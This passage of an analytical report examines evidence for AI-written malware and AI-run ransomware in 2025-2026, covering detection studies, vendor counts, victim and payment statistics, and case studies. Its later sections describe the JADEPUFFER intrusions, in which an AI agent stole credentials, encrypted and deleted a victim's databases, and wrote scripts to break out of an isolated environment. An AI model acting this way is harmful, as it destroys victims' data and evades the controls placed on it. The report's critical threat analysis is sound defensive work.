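Some laboratory results make it look easy to identify a model from its code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) trained detectors to tell which model had written a program in C, and the best was right 97.6% of the time. When the researchers removed the comments from the code, one detector's accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 93.7%. This suggests that a criminal can't hide a model's involvement just by deleting the kind of comments that drew attention to Slopoly.

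But those detectors chose from a list of models whose code they had been trained on, and an analyst with an unknown script has no such list. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) also warns that a model's coding habits can change quickly when its maker releases a new version, and that different models' styles may converge.

Orel and colleagues made the test harder by giving detectors unfamiliar kinds of code. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed detections and false alarms. Detectors averaged 0.63 at separating human code from machine code when the language and type of program were familiar. The average fell to 0.42 on new languages and about 0.2 on new types of program. Random guessing would have scored 0.46. Malware is likely to be a new type of program for a detector trained on programming exercises.

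Identifying the model was even harder. The best detector scored 0.33 at choosing among eleven families of models and human authors. The detectors averaged 0.15 on models they had seen in training and 0.05 on new ones. IBM said it couldn't identify the model behind Slopoly, which is unsurprising given these scores.

Detectors also struggled with mixed authorship. When a model had revised or completed code written by people, the best detector labelled 58% of the samples as purely machine-written. This is a serious limitation for malware, since experienced developers may more often use a model to finish a script than to write all of it. In the test of human against machine code, the mistakes shared by all the detectors were cases of human code labelled as machine-written. Anyone who uses such a tool to count AI-written malware will therefore probably overcount it.

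All of these experiments used source code. IBM is probably right that compiled malware is harder to identify as AI-written, because compilation discards comments and usually variable names. If Slopoly had been compiled, two of IBM's main clues would have been lost: its descriptive names and the comment describing it as polymorphic. The text of its log messages would normally survive, unless the developer hid it.

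Analysts can use a decompiler to turn machine instructions back into readable code, but it can't recover names that no longer exist. *FidelityGPT* (2025), a study of decompilation, describes attempts to predict suitable names instead, increasingly with language models. Such tools make authorship harder to judge, because a model may have supplied the clear variable names an analyst sees even if it didn't write the malware.

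The strongest public evidence that AI wrote a compiled program has come from records outside the program, such as VoidLink's planning documents. Most investigators won't have records like these.

This uncertainty hardly matters to a company under attack, which has to remove the backdoor and close the attacker's way in whether a person or an AI wrote the code. It does matter to people trying to measure how much criminals use AI, and their counts are likely to be especially unreliable for compiled malware.

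### What defenders should do

IBM's first recommendation addresses ClickFix, the trick that began the attack, rather than AI-written code. IBM suggests disabling the keyboard shortcut that opens the Windows Run box, or monitoring the part of the Windows registry that records what people have entered there. Most office workers would not miss the shortcut. Disabling it would have interfered with this attack before any malware arrived, although criminals could tell visitors to paste the command somewhere else.

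The second recommendation is to rely more on behaviour-based detection than on signatures or rules for particular malware. The experiments support this, but they don't justify abandoning signatures, which are fast, use few resources, and still catch the old tools that many criminals reuse. A sensible defender would keep signatures for known malware and write behaviour rules for the steps every intruder has to take, such as maintaining access and running commands.

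The missing commands in the Slopoly case show that good records matter as much as good alarms. The PowerShell study used Sysmon, a free Microsoft program that records when one program starts another, along with Windows' own log of PowerShell activity. Slopoly passed each command to the Windows command prompt, so records like these, copied to a separate machine that the intruders couldn't reach, would probably have shown what they did, which can't be learned from the script itself.

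When malware belongs to a known family, analysts can look up an existing report. A new tool needs its own examination, and more files will seem to need one if automatic grouping fails as often as it did in the experiment by Hortea and colleagues. If every incident brings a new tool, analysts might cope by leaving full analysis for tools that do something unusual. For a plain backdoor, they first need to know which server it contacts, how it restarts and which accounts the intruder used, and they can act on that without understanding every line of code.

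Language models can do some of the defenders' work. In *Trident*, a model reads the record of a program's behaviour in a sandbox and writes detection rules from it. Some of these rules raised so many false alarms that using the rules unchecked gave poor results. *LCC-LLM* (2026), a study of language models as malware analysts, warns that the models can invent threats and make claims that the code doesn't support.

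Andam and colleagues reduced this risk in their own system by having a separate program first decide whether a file is malicious, and using the model only to explain the observed behaviour in a report. Someone still has to check the report, but that is usually quicker than starting from scratch. For a script as simple as Slopoly, a model could plausibly save an analyst about as much effort as the script's author saved by using one to write it.

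Nearly all of this was good advice before criminals had language models. Malware builders and crypting services were already producing files that no scanner had seen, so a company that relied on file hashes was badly protected in 2020 too. AI makes that weakness cheaper to exploit, including for criminals who would not have paid for crypting.

The advice has changed more for the analysts who study these groups. They could once treat similar code as fairly good evidence of a shared developer, and polished code as a sign of a capable one. Now that anyone can use a model to write code, both inferences need support from other evidence, such as the servers, the stolen accounts or the ransom note.

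## Counts of AI-linked malware and ransomware attacks in 2026

IBM supported its reading of Slopoly by citing similar observations from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. Unit 42 responds to hundreds of serious intrusions a year, enough cases in principle to show how common AI-written tools are in ransomware attacks.

### One case among 750

Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, published in February 2026, draws on more than 750 major incidents that the company's Unit 42 team handled in 2025. It states that attackers moved that year "from experimentation to routine operational use" of AI. Its evidence about ransomware tools comes from a single investigation, in which Unit 42 recovered scripts that the intruders had used to coordinate their spread through the network, disable security controls and launch their malware on hundreds of machines. The scripts had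 unusually thorough comments, variants made from a template, and fallback steps, which the report describes as "consistent with AI-assisted development."

These clues resemble the ones IBM found in Slopoly, so they have the same weakness. Criminals were also using templates long before they had language models. "Consistent with" is a more cautious phrase than IBM's "strongly suggests". But in one respect this case supports IBM's argument better than Slopoly does, because the scripts carried out much of the attack, and nobody knows whether Slopoly carried out any of its own.

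Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the other incidents it checked for AI-written code, or how many of those contained any. Its report therefore adds a second possible case to IBM's but doesn't give a rate.

Some of its other examples don't involve malware. In one extortion case, the criminals' replies were so uniform in tone and timing that Unit 42 suspected they were using templates or a model. In another, an amateur stole sensitive data without a plan for demanding money, then asked a model to write one. The amateur recorded a threat video in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script word for word.

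Unit 42 reports that in the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025, attackers were stealing data within 72 minutes of getting in, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. It presents this figure in its section on AI, next to a simulated AI-assisted attack that took 25 minutes. But the report doesn't compare real intrusions that involved AI with ones that didn't, so the figure doesn't isolate AI's effect.

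A fairly small change in the cases could also have produced the drop from 285 to 72 minutes. The share of incidents in which attackers stole data within an hour rose only from 19% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. If these percentages cover the same incidents as the 285- and 72-minute figures, the share of thefts that took less than 72 minutes rose by at most six percentage points, from at least 19% to 25%. The median theft in 2025 still took two days.

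The mix of cases was also changing. Data from online business applications was relevant to 23% of investigations, up from 18%, and the share of extortion cases that involved encryption fell from 92% to 78%. An intruder who logs in to a cloud service with a stolen password can start downloading files almost immediately, without malware or AI. Attack times are also measured only from when the attacker gets in, so they don't include any time a group saves by having a model write its backdoor beforehand.

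In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, which followed the February report, two members of the team differed on how much emphasis to give AI. Andy Piazza, senior director of threat intelligence, said the team had not observed a meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities. He thought media coverage made AI-enabled campaigns look more prominent than they were. His colleague Richard Emerson agreed that AI had not created fundamentally new ways to break into systems, but stressed that attackers were using it in more sophisticated ways. He cited a case in which an AI agent managed several stages of an extortion operation.

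### The 405 samples

In August 2026, Unit 42 published a study that counted files instead of incidents. The team collected 405 distinct files from its own malware analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. It deliberately used broad criteria. A file qualified if AI was part of how the malware worked, reached victims or was branded, so a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename could qualify.

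Unit 42 then looked for the hashes of these files in telemetry, the records that a security firm's products send back from customers' machines. Of the 405 files, 12 (3%) had appeared on computers running its Cortex XDR protection software, and all 12 set off alerts. About 15 to 20 were among the files that customers' firewalls and computers had forwarded for analysis. The firm says its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer.

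The largest group among the rest was code written to demonstrate a technique. Some of the ransomware in this group used a Bitcoin payment address from which nobody can recover the money. Other files came from companies testing whether their defences would detect AI malware they had read about. A third group was ordinary malware disguised as an AI product. These files are dangerous to anyone who installs them, but they have no connection to AI beyond the name.

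The 12 files that did reach customers are a mixed group too.

| Malware | Files | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several research teams think a model helped write it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | 1 | Unit 42 calls it a trojanized AI application |
| Oyster backdoor, in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write this kind of delivery code |
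| Rhadamanthys, a password stealer | 1 | Earlier research found it at the end of an AI-enabled chain of infection |
| A file posing as part of 360 Total Security | 1 | Attackers distributed it alongside AI-branded lures |

(Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list contains eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.)

FunkSec is the only family in the table for which Unit 42 cites a specific judgement that a model wrote part of the malware itself. The 12 files are therefore several versions of one AI-assisted ransomware program and four files with looser connections to AI.

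Unit 42 also treats the FunkSec files as evidence of speed, because the developer produced seven versions between 1 and 6 January 2025. This is weak evidence, since a programmer working without AI may compile a program several times a day, and Unit 42 doesn't say how much changed between versions.

### What the 3% measures

The study's biggest problem is that its data are old. It came out in August 2026 and describes AI malware as it "currently" is, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025. Its network records start earlier and also end in June 2025. The count therefore stops more than six months before IBM found Slopoly, so it can't be used to confirm or refute a shift that IBM thought was just starting in March 2026.

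The dates may also have lowered the percentage. A file created after June 2025 could not have appeared in the records, even if criminals used it widely later. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 were created after that month. PromptLock, the university prototype that ESET found in August 2025, would be one example if the collection includes it.

The 3% also comes from an unrepresentative collection, because researchers upload prototypes to public repositories for others to see, while criminals have good reason not to upload working backdoors. If ten more universities published demonstrations, the percentage would fall even if the number of attacks stayed the same. A count of files also doesn't measure how far each one spread. Recipe Lister was a single file, but it reached more than 50 organisations and set off about 9,600 alerts.

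Slopoly shows how such a study could miss real criminal use. Unit 42 searched for exact hashes, which probably differ from one copy of Slopoly to the next. Even if Unit 42 had collected IBM's redacted copy from VirusTotal and searched the right months, it would not have found the script on the victim's server.

An analyst might have mistaken Slopoly for research code because of its detailed log. Unit 42 lists "verbose debug logging that no operational threat actor would leave enabled" as a typical sign of a prototype.

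Palo Alto Networks' finding that it blocked everything comes from its own products and applies only to machines that had them installed. The firm's February report describes companies that had endpoint protection throughout one business unit but missing or degraded protection in another. Criminals can succeed by finding the poorly protected units.

The study didn't measure how AI affects the speed of malware development or the malware's success rate, although SecurityWeek's headline was that AI increases only the speed. The evidence for speed is mostly the FunkSec versions. A success rate is the share of attempted attacks that worked, and as far as Unit 42 could tell, most of the 405 files were never part of an attempt. Judging AI's effect on that rate would also require a comparison with ordinary malware, since many ordinary malware files probably never reach any one firm's customers either.

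In the article itself, Kovacs concludes more narrowly that AI helps attackers build and vary their tools faster but doesn't make the tools harder to detect. The second claim is consistent with the 12 files, which conventional methods detected, and with laboratory evidence that AI-written malware often behaves like other malware. But the study covers only one vendor's customers in early 2025, and coding models have improved a great deal since then.

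### Larger counts

The security firm Arctic Wolf used a different definition and found 22,331 files, about 55 times as many as Unit 42 collected. It searched several malware repositories for files from February 2025 to February 2026 that matched its rules for signs of AI, such as tutorial-style comments, emoji and built-in connections to a model.

Signature-based antivirus products detected no malicious code in 39% of these files. Arctic Wolf suggests that the authors were evading detection or had written something new. Some of the files may not have been working malware. The firm found samples that crashed at once because they tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows password-stealing program, as if it were a Python library. Rules based on comments and emoji may also pick up harmless scripts in a repository.

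Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files, or roughly 310, to known attackers or targeted attacks. This is the part of its count most relevant to IBM's claim about prominent criminal groups. The figure is probably too low, because linking a file to a group is difficult and most files in a repository come with little information about where they were used. The firm thinks established attackers are adding AI to their existing development process rather than replacing it, and Slopoly seems to fit that pattern.

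Neither count would include an intruder who used AI without leaving a malicious file. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns tracked by Unit 42 in which AI agents carried out intrusions with standard tools. This may be why the firm could publish a reassuring study of malware files and, two days later, a much more alarming warning. According to *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026), the firm was most worried about attacks that use AI agents.

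Symantec, a security firm owned by Broadcom, counts AI-assisted attacks rather than files. In *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, a November 2026 report on one of these attacks, the firm says it has investigated "dozens" since May, most of them in September, and concludes that the pace has increased sharply.

Symantec's count is more recent than Unit 42's telemetry and closer to what IBM predicted, because it concerns attacks on real organisations. But "dozens" is too vague to compare with next year's figure, and Symantec doesn't say how many attacks without AI it investigated over the same months. One busy group could account for much of September's total. Symantec's analysts may also have become better at recognising AI-written commands, or started looking for them more often.

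If most of the cases since May were in September, October had fewer, even though the report came out in mid-November. Either the surge had eased or Symantec had not finished investigating the October cases. The total may also be too low, because an intruder who edits a model's output before using it may leave no signs of AI. Two earlier intrusions shared files or servers with the retail case but showed no such signs.

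### Ransomware victims

If AI lets ransomware groups attack more organisations, the number of victims should eventually rise. The usual measure is the number of organisations that groups name on their leak sites, where they threaten to publish stolen data. The table combines quarterly counts by the security firm Check Point from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026), and Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* (2025). The figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from OffSeq's *The State of Ransomware* (2025), a repost of Check Point's text, and the latest figure comes from Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026).

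| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,285 | 2,122 | −7% |
| Second | 1,607 | 2,139 | +33% |
| Third | 1,592 | 2,830 | +78% |
| Fourth | 2,416 | Not yet over | |

The total rose by 29% over the first three quarters. The first-quarter fall is misleading because a group called Cl0p raised the early 2025 count by naming about 390 victims of a single campaign. Excluding Cl0p from both years, the first-quarter total rose by 5.3% in 2026.

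Other trackers also found a very busy third quarter. Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, reports 2,627 claimed attacks, as counted by the research firm Comparitech, and Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*, gives a figure of almost 3,000. If the trackers all count what the same criminals claim, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. New groups in particular have a reason to exaggerate, as FunkSec seems to have done by recycling old leaks.

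The rise that IBM's argument predicts did happen, and it was steepest after IBM's report. But ransomware had been growing for some time. The first quarter of 2026 had more than twice as many victims as the first quarter of 2024, and the number of victims was flat through the first half of 2026, below the level of the last quarter of 2025.

All of the growth in victims between the first and third quarters of 2026 came from outside the ten largest groups, whereas IBM's evidence was about adoption by high-profile groups. According to Davison, the ten largest groups accounted for 71% of victims in the first quarter and 49% in the third. Applied to the totals, those shares mean that the top ten's victims fell from about 1,510 to about 1,390, while other groups' victims rose from about 610 to about 1,440.

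The number of active brands rose from 91 to 117 between the second and third quarters, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had made it easier to start a ransomware operation, but it would also happen if experienced criminals kept changing groups and names. For example, an affiliate founded The Gentlemen after leaving Qilin in a dispute over a commission of about $48,000. The Gentlemen went from no victims in August 2025 to second place a year later.

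The monthly figures don't closely match Symantec's. Victims peaked at 1,042 in August and fell to 824 in September, the month with most of the AI-assisted attacks Symantec saw. But groups often name victims some time after breaking in, so September attacks could appear in later counts.

### Payments

Ransomware groups' income did not rise with the number of victims in 2025. The Record reports that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in ransoms for that year, while claimed attacks rose by 50%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) describes this as an 8% fall from 2024, but that compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. Chainalysis first estimated $813 million for 2024, then raised the figure to $892 million as it identified more payments. It expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900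 million. On a like-for-like basis, income was nearly flat, and average income per claimed attack fell by about a third.

Trackers agree that few victims now pay but disagree about how quickly payment rates fell. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's rates as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, already had a rate of 28% in the first quarter of 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025). Coveware sees what its own clients decide, while Chainalysis works from payments it can trace, so the two sets of rates shouldn't be combined in one series.

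The share of victims who paid continued to fall in 2026. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a new low in the second quarter, when only 15% of victims paid if the criminals had stolen data without encrypting anything. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise in the third quarter, though nearly 80% of cases still ended without payment. The median payment that quarter rose 167% from the previous quarter to $400,000, while the average fell 45% to about $1.03 million. Swings this large suggest that a few cases can strongly affect the figures.

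IBM predicted more attacks, not more profitable ones, so low payment rates are not evidence against its prediction. They do give groups another reason to attack more organisations, because when fewer victims pay, a group needs more of them to keep its income steady, whether or not it uses AI.

### Other explanations for the rise

Falling payment rates can also raise the victim count without any extra attacks, because groups mostly publish the names of organisations that refuse to pay. By Coveware's figures, the share refusing rose from 77% in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 80% a year later. If groups named every organisation that refused and no others, this would add only about 4% to the count, too little to explain a rise of 78%. By Chainalysis's figures, the share refusing would have risen from 36% to 71% in 2025, enough to nearly double the count by itself. However, Coveware's lower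 payment rate for early 2024 makes such a sudden change doubtful.

Ready-made access to networks probably explains more of the increase. Check Point Research found that The Gentlemen had already broken into about 14,700 FortiGate devices (firewalls that also provide remote access), mostly through one known flaw, and had 969 working passwords for others. The group's victims rose from 40 in the last quarter of 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026 and 339 in the third. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) links an 11% rise in attacks on industrial organisations to flaws in similar devices at the edge of a network. Palmer points to competition between The Gentlemen and Qilin.

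Many groups have also stopped encrypting files. Coveware describes the Silent Ransom Group, whose internal chats leaked in 2026, as relying on phone calls, data theft from cloud services and insiders with physical access. Skipping encryption removes some of the slowest work in an attack, so a group can attack more victims with the same number of people. This explanation doesn't fit well with IBM's emphasis on malware, because groups that don't encrypt files need less of it.

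AI could be contributing to several of these changes. A model can help attackers find flawed devices, write convincing emails or sort through stolen files, and counts of malware or leak-site victims would not show that help. The totals are compatible with IBM's forecast, but they would be much the same if cheap access and a shift to simple data theft had caused most of the growth.

Incident response firms are in the best position to tell these explanations apart. Unit 42 could record whether it found AI-written code or commands in each of its roughly 750 cases a year, and publish the cases where it found neither as well. Using the same criteria every year would show whether AI use was spreading among ransomware groups, and whether the groups that used it were the ones attacking more victims.

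## Later intrusions with signs of AI use

IBM expected criminals to go from having models write their malware to having models direct their attacks. Security firms have since described four intrusions relevant to this forecast, all between June and September 2026. Their investigators could see many of the commands the intruders ran, which IBM couldn't do for Slopoly. In the simplest case a model probably wrote one script, while in the most advanced a model carried out most of an extortion attack.

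### A script for mapping a network

The closest parallel to Slopoly is a PowerShell script that an intruder ran on 3 June. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* reconstructs the script from Windows' log of PowerShell activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* dates Huntress' analysis to 8 July.

The intruder had stolen credentials, probably came in through the victim's VPN, and opened a Remote Desktop session on a server. Within minutes, the script was listing the network's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later, the intruder brought in a legitimate program that moves files to Amazon's cloud storage and that criminals often use to steal data. The intruder then used a well-known tool to search for more shared folders.

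Huntress called the script "undeniably AI-generated". Its title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests that someone kept pasting errors into a chatbot until the code ran. The script tried five ways of finding the server that controls the network, where a person would normally pick one or two. The last used a placeholder server name that the intruder had not replaced. The script also printed its progress in several colours and produced a web page summarising what it had collected, an odd feature for an intruder to want.

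These clues are stronger evidence of AI use than Slopoly's tidy comments, because a competent programmer has little reason to design a report page for an intrusion. But "undeniably" is too strong. The intruder left a placeholder unedited, which people also do with scripts they copy from forums. The title would also suit a script posted online for others to use, and Huntress doesn't mention looking for a public original.

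Huntress has relied on weak evidence of authorship before. Its *Reflecting on AI in 2025* includes a screenshot of its analysts asking an AI whether AI had written a script. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence because even purpose-built detectors do badly on unfamiliar kinds of code.

The script probably helped the intruder more than Slopoly helped Hive0163, since the theft seems to have followed soon after the script ran. Free tools already map Windows networks, though, and the script's advantage over them was that no signature would match it. Huntress (2026) described the tooling as "one off" in its summary of the month. That would make it an example of what IBM calls ephemeral malware, but records from one victim can't show whether the intruder used the same script elsewhere.

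The model only wrote the script, and a person ran the attack. Huntress stressed that AI wasn't "changing the game" in this incident.

### A stalled attack on a retailer

Symantec's September case comes closer to a model directing an intrusion. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes intruders on a web server who seemed to change their methods overnight.

On 22 September the intruders typed their commands by hand. Symantec counted 110 distinct actions, about 45 characters long on average, with three typing errors that they corrected within seconds. Security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run. They launched the same blocked loader five times in about 20 minutes without changing anything.

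The next day they ran about 50 scripts in roughly two hours. The median script was more than 500 characters long, and none contained a typing error. Typing around 25,000 characters would take a person the full two hours at about 40 words a minute, leaving no time to read the results. The scripts examined SolarWinds Orion, a program the retailer used to monitor its systems. About ten minutes after first querying it, the intruders were using a component supplied with Orion to run commands on a second server.

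The comments make it unlikely that the attackers pasted in scripts prepared earlier. Several scripts opened with comments that stated a hypothesis, cited earlier results and revised a previous conclusion. According to one comment, some negative results had come through a connection known to be unreliable, so the test needed repeating from another machine. Nobody could have written that before seeing the results, and few people would write it out in a command they meant to run once.

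Symantec has high confidence that AI helped and moderate confidence that a person was copying results into an AI tool and pasting the next script back. The scripts arrived at least seven seconds apart, with pauses of two to eight minutes before changes of strategy. The firm couldn't identify the model.

This is the closest thing in the public record to a before-and-after comparison, but it has several problems. Most seriously, similar scripts had appeared on three database servers in the same network on 18 September, four days before the hand-typed commands. The intruders therefore probably had AI help before the attack on the web server stalled. The typing errors show only that someone typed the commands, possibly following a chatbot's advice.

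Symantec noticed that comments disappeared after the 18th and returned in a different style, and suggests that the intruders may have used more than one model. Someone else could also have taken over on the 23rd, which would fit the same changes.

The intruders also changed tactics. Security software had been blocking programs they brought with them, but they got into the second server through software that was already installed. An experienced intruder who knew Orion might have found the same route without AI. A model could plausibly supply quick knowledge of an unfamiliar product, and ten minutes is fast for someone who has just been relaunching a blocked file. However, the ten minutes do not include the days the intruders had already spent in the network.

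The intruders searched checkout systems for passwords and later took credentials for the wider network, possibly to prepare for ransomware. Symantec saw no data theft or encryption.

### Retries in a school network

Bitdefender's case also dates from September. An affiliate using the 3AM ransomware had broken into a British school and wanted to reach others run by the same organisation. The organisation kept the schools' accounts in separate directories, and the affiliate configured these to trust one another so that an account from one school could log on at another. This is fiddly because the settings on both sides must match, and one wrong detail makes the setup fail.

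Baciu relies heavily on the time between commands. On 13 September the attacker ran a PowerShell command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, then took another 47 seconds to rewrite the whole command for an older Windows tool. Across nine retries, the delay ranged from 40 to 101 seconds regardless of how much of the command had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes.

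The pattern is informative because a person needs much longer to rewrite a command than to change one word, while a model does either in seconds. Most of the model's delay comes from running the command and passing the result back, which takes about as long in both cases. Baciu thinks a person chose each new task and a model handled the retries.

Nine retries are a small sample. If the failing command took half a minute or more to time out, that delay would make the intervals more alike whether a person or an AI was writing the commands. An attacker could also paste ready-made alternatives from a file at this pace.

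The commands provide some evidence of AI use. One tried to contact the victim's backup software with a port and login method that don't match the manufacturer's documentation. Models often make this kind of mistake when they write from memory, but so do people. The attacker also left numbered revisions of the same script and output that included its own labels.

Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's machine, so Baciu doesn't claim to know which model was involved, or whether a program or a person carried messages between the model and the victim's network. The firm called the attack a hybrid. Woollacott (2026) kept that word in the headline, *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, but the summary line supplied with the article refers to "AI-automated attacks".

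### JADEPUFFER

The attack in which a model did the most work came before both September cases. The cloud security firm Sysdig observed it in late June and named the operator JADEPUFFER. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) called the attack "the first documented case of agentic ransomware".

The intrusion began through an unpatched flaw on an internet-facing server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. An AI agent searched the machine for passwords and keys, and got into a storage service that still used its default password. It then attacked a separate production server, where it logged in to the database as an administrator and took over a service that stores settings for other software. It encrypted all 1,342 of those settings, deleted the originals, left a ransom note, and then deleted entire databases.

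The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim couldn't recover the settings even by paying the ransom. A copy of the key might conceivably survive in the agent's own logs, but nothing suggests that the operator planned for this.

#### The evidence for a model

Clark offers four lines of evidence. One is that the short programs the agent sent were full of comments explaining each step, including which databases were likely to yield the most. People rarely annotate code they intend to run once and discard.

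The agent also corrected its mistakes quickly. It created an administrator account but failed to log in. Twelve seconds later it tested two possible causes, and 31 seconds after the failed login it sent a 15-line program that deleted the faulty account and created a working one by a different method. Other fixes were just as specific. When a database rejected a deletion because its records were linked to another database, the next attempt first switched off the check for linked records.

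As a third line of evidence, Clark reports that the agent read some ordinary text on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. He doesn't reveal the text or the action. A simple scanner couldn't have understood the text, but a person could. The attack's speed makes a person less likely, though a script with built-in alternatives can also be fast. Comprehension and speed together are much more convincing than either alone, because the attacker, human or not, could both understand what it read and write a suitable program within half a minute.

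The last piece of evidence is weak. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark acknowledges that the operator may control it.

Clark mentions "planted" text and a captured file inside a "jail", which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy belonging to researchers, though Sysdig doesn't say so. A decoy would explain how the firm recorded more than 600 of the agent's programs. The database server was a different machine, which Clark describes as a victim's production system.

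#### "First" and "fully"

*Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) introduced the attack as "fully agentic ransomware." Sysdig's report doesn't use that phrase, but it comes close with "fully automated campaign" and "driven end-to-end" by a language model.

Clark then described a larger human role in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. A person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also hadn't found the database password during the attack. Clark's report says the password's origin is unknown, while CyberScoop took this to mean that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* argues that none of this contradicts Sysdig's original claim. That is fair if the claim covers only the technical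 work after the operator chose a target.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, objected to coverage that lost sight of the operator. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes him as saying that the operator seemed unskilled because they let a model encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key. This is a good argument against calling the attack "fully" agentic, and it complicates Clark's view that ransomware now requires only the money to run an agent, not skill. The operator got through the technical steps without much apparent skill but mishandled the key, which is what gives a victim a reason to pay.

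The attack also needed a password from somewhere else. According to Silicon Canals, automating the technical work moves the bottleneck to choosing victims, preparing servers and getting credentials. Its article also reports a correction to CyberScoop's claim that the attack used several models. CyberScoop had based that claim on the agent's handling of keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Clark later explained that the agent had stolen those keys, and that Sysdig didn't know which model was running the agent.

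The word "first" is better supported, within limits. In November 2025, Anthropic announced what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025), so JADEPUFFER can be a first only for ransomware. By August, the claim had softened to "one of the first documented cases" in the description of *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode with Clark as a guest. None of these critics names an earlier ransomware attack that a model carried out to the same extent.

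#### The second attack

The operator returned to the same Langflow server in July, after Sysdig had published its findings. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) links the attacks through the contact address in both ransom notes. This time the agent used ENCFORGE, a compiled program that encrypts about 180 file types, including AI models and training data. ENCFORGE encrypts its file encryption key with a public key, much as Interlock's encryptor does, so the operator could sell victims a working decryption key.

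The agent first failed to download ENCFORGE into the isolated environment where it was working. It then wrote a series of scripts, each fixing a fault in the one before, and in about five and a half minutes had one designed to put the program on the underlying machine. No antivirus product detected ENCFORGE when Sysdig checked.

ZeroFox, another security firm, sees this as a three-week development cycle. It thinks a shortage of people who can put all the steps of an attack together has very likely been the main limit on ransomware, and that an agent can now fill that gap. If so, AI-operated attacks matter far more to the volume of ransomware than AI-written backdoors do. But Sysdig doesn't establish when work on ENCFORGE began or whether a model wrote it. The operator could have had it all along, or bought it. And if the Langflow server was a decoy, the July attack may not have harmed anyone.

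### Comparing the evidence

| Intrusion | Traces in the code | Timing | Investigators' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-mapping script, June | Unedited placeholder, five fallbacks, "FULLY FIXED" title | Not used as evidence | A model "undeniably" wrote the script |
| JADEPUFFER, June | Comments explaining targets and purpose, fixes specific to each error | Working fix 31 seconds after a failed login | A model ran the attack after a person set it up |
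| Retailer, September | Long scripts without typing errors, comments that revise earlier conclusions | At least 7 seconds between scripts, longer pauses before new strategies | High confidence in AI help, moderate in a person relaying it |
| British schools, September | Numbered revisions, wrong details for the backup software | Retries after 40 to 101 seconds, whatever the size of the change | Partly a person, partly behaviour like an agent's |

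IBM judged Slopoly by the style of one finished file. Huntress used much the same method, so its conclusion has the same weakness, though to a lesser degree because its clues were more telling.

A neat programmer or an old template can explain a tidy script. That explanation mostly doesn't work for the comments in the retailer's case, because it doesn't account for a comment that reconsiders a result from the same network. JADEPUFFER's comments fall between Slopoly's and those in the retailer's case. Many only describe what the code does, as Slopoly's did, but others weigh up particular databases. Comments are also easy to remove, and Symantec's data had none for several days.

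That kind of cleaning doesn't remove timing evidence, which doesn't depend on what the code looks like but does need something to be compared with. Symantec could compare the scripts with commands typed on the same server the day before, and Baciu compared retries with new tasks in the same attack. Clark compared 31 seconds with a general sense of how fast people work, which is reasonable for a 15-line correction but would not be for a one-word change. No firm seems to have published how often such patterns appear in attacks that people carried out without AI, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

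Timing is less useful for telling an agent from a person with a chatbot. Symantec thought gaps of seven seconds or more were consistent with someone copying and pasting. JADEPUFFER's programs arrived 11 to 19 seconds apart during the correction that Clark treats as the most precise evidence of autonomy, so by that standard a person could have pasted them. The number of programs is better evidence of an agent, since relaying more than 600 by hand would be tedious, although Clark doesn't say how long they took.

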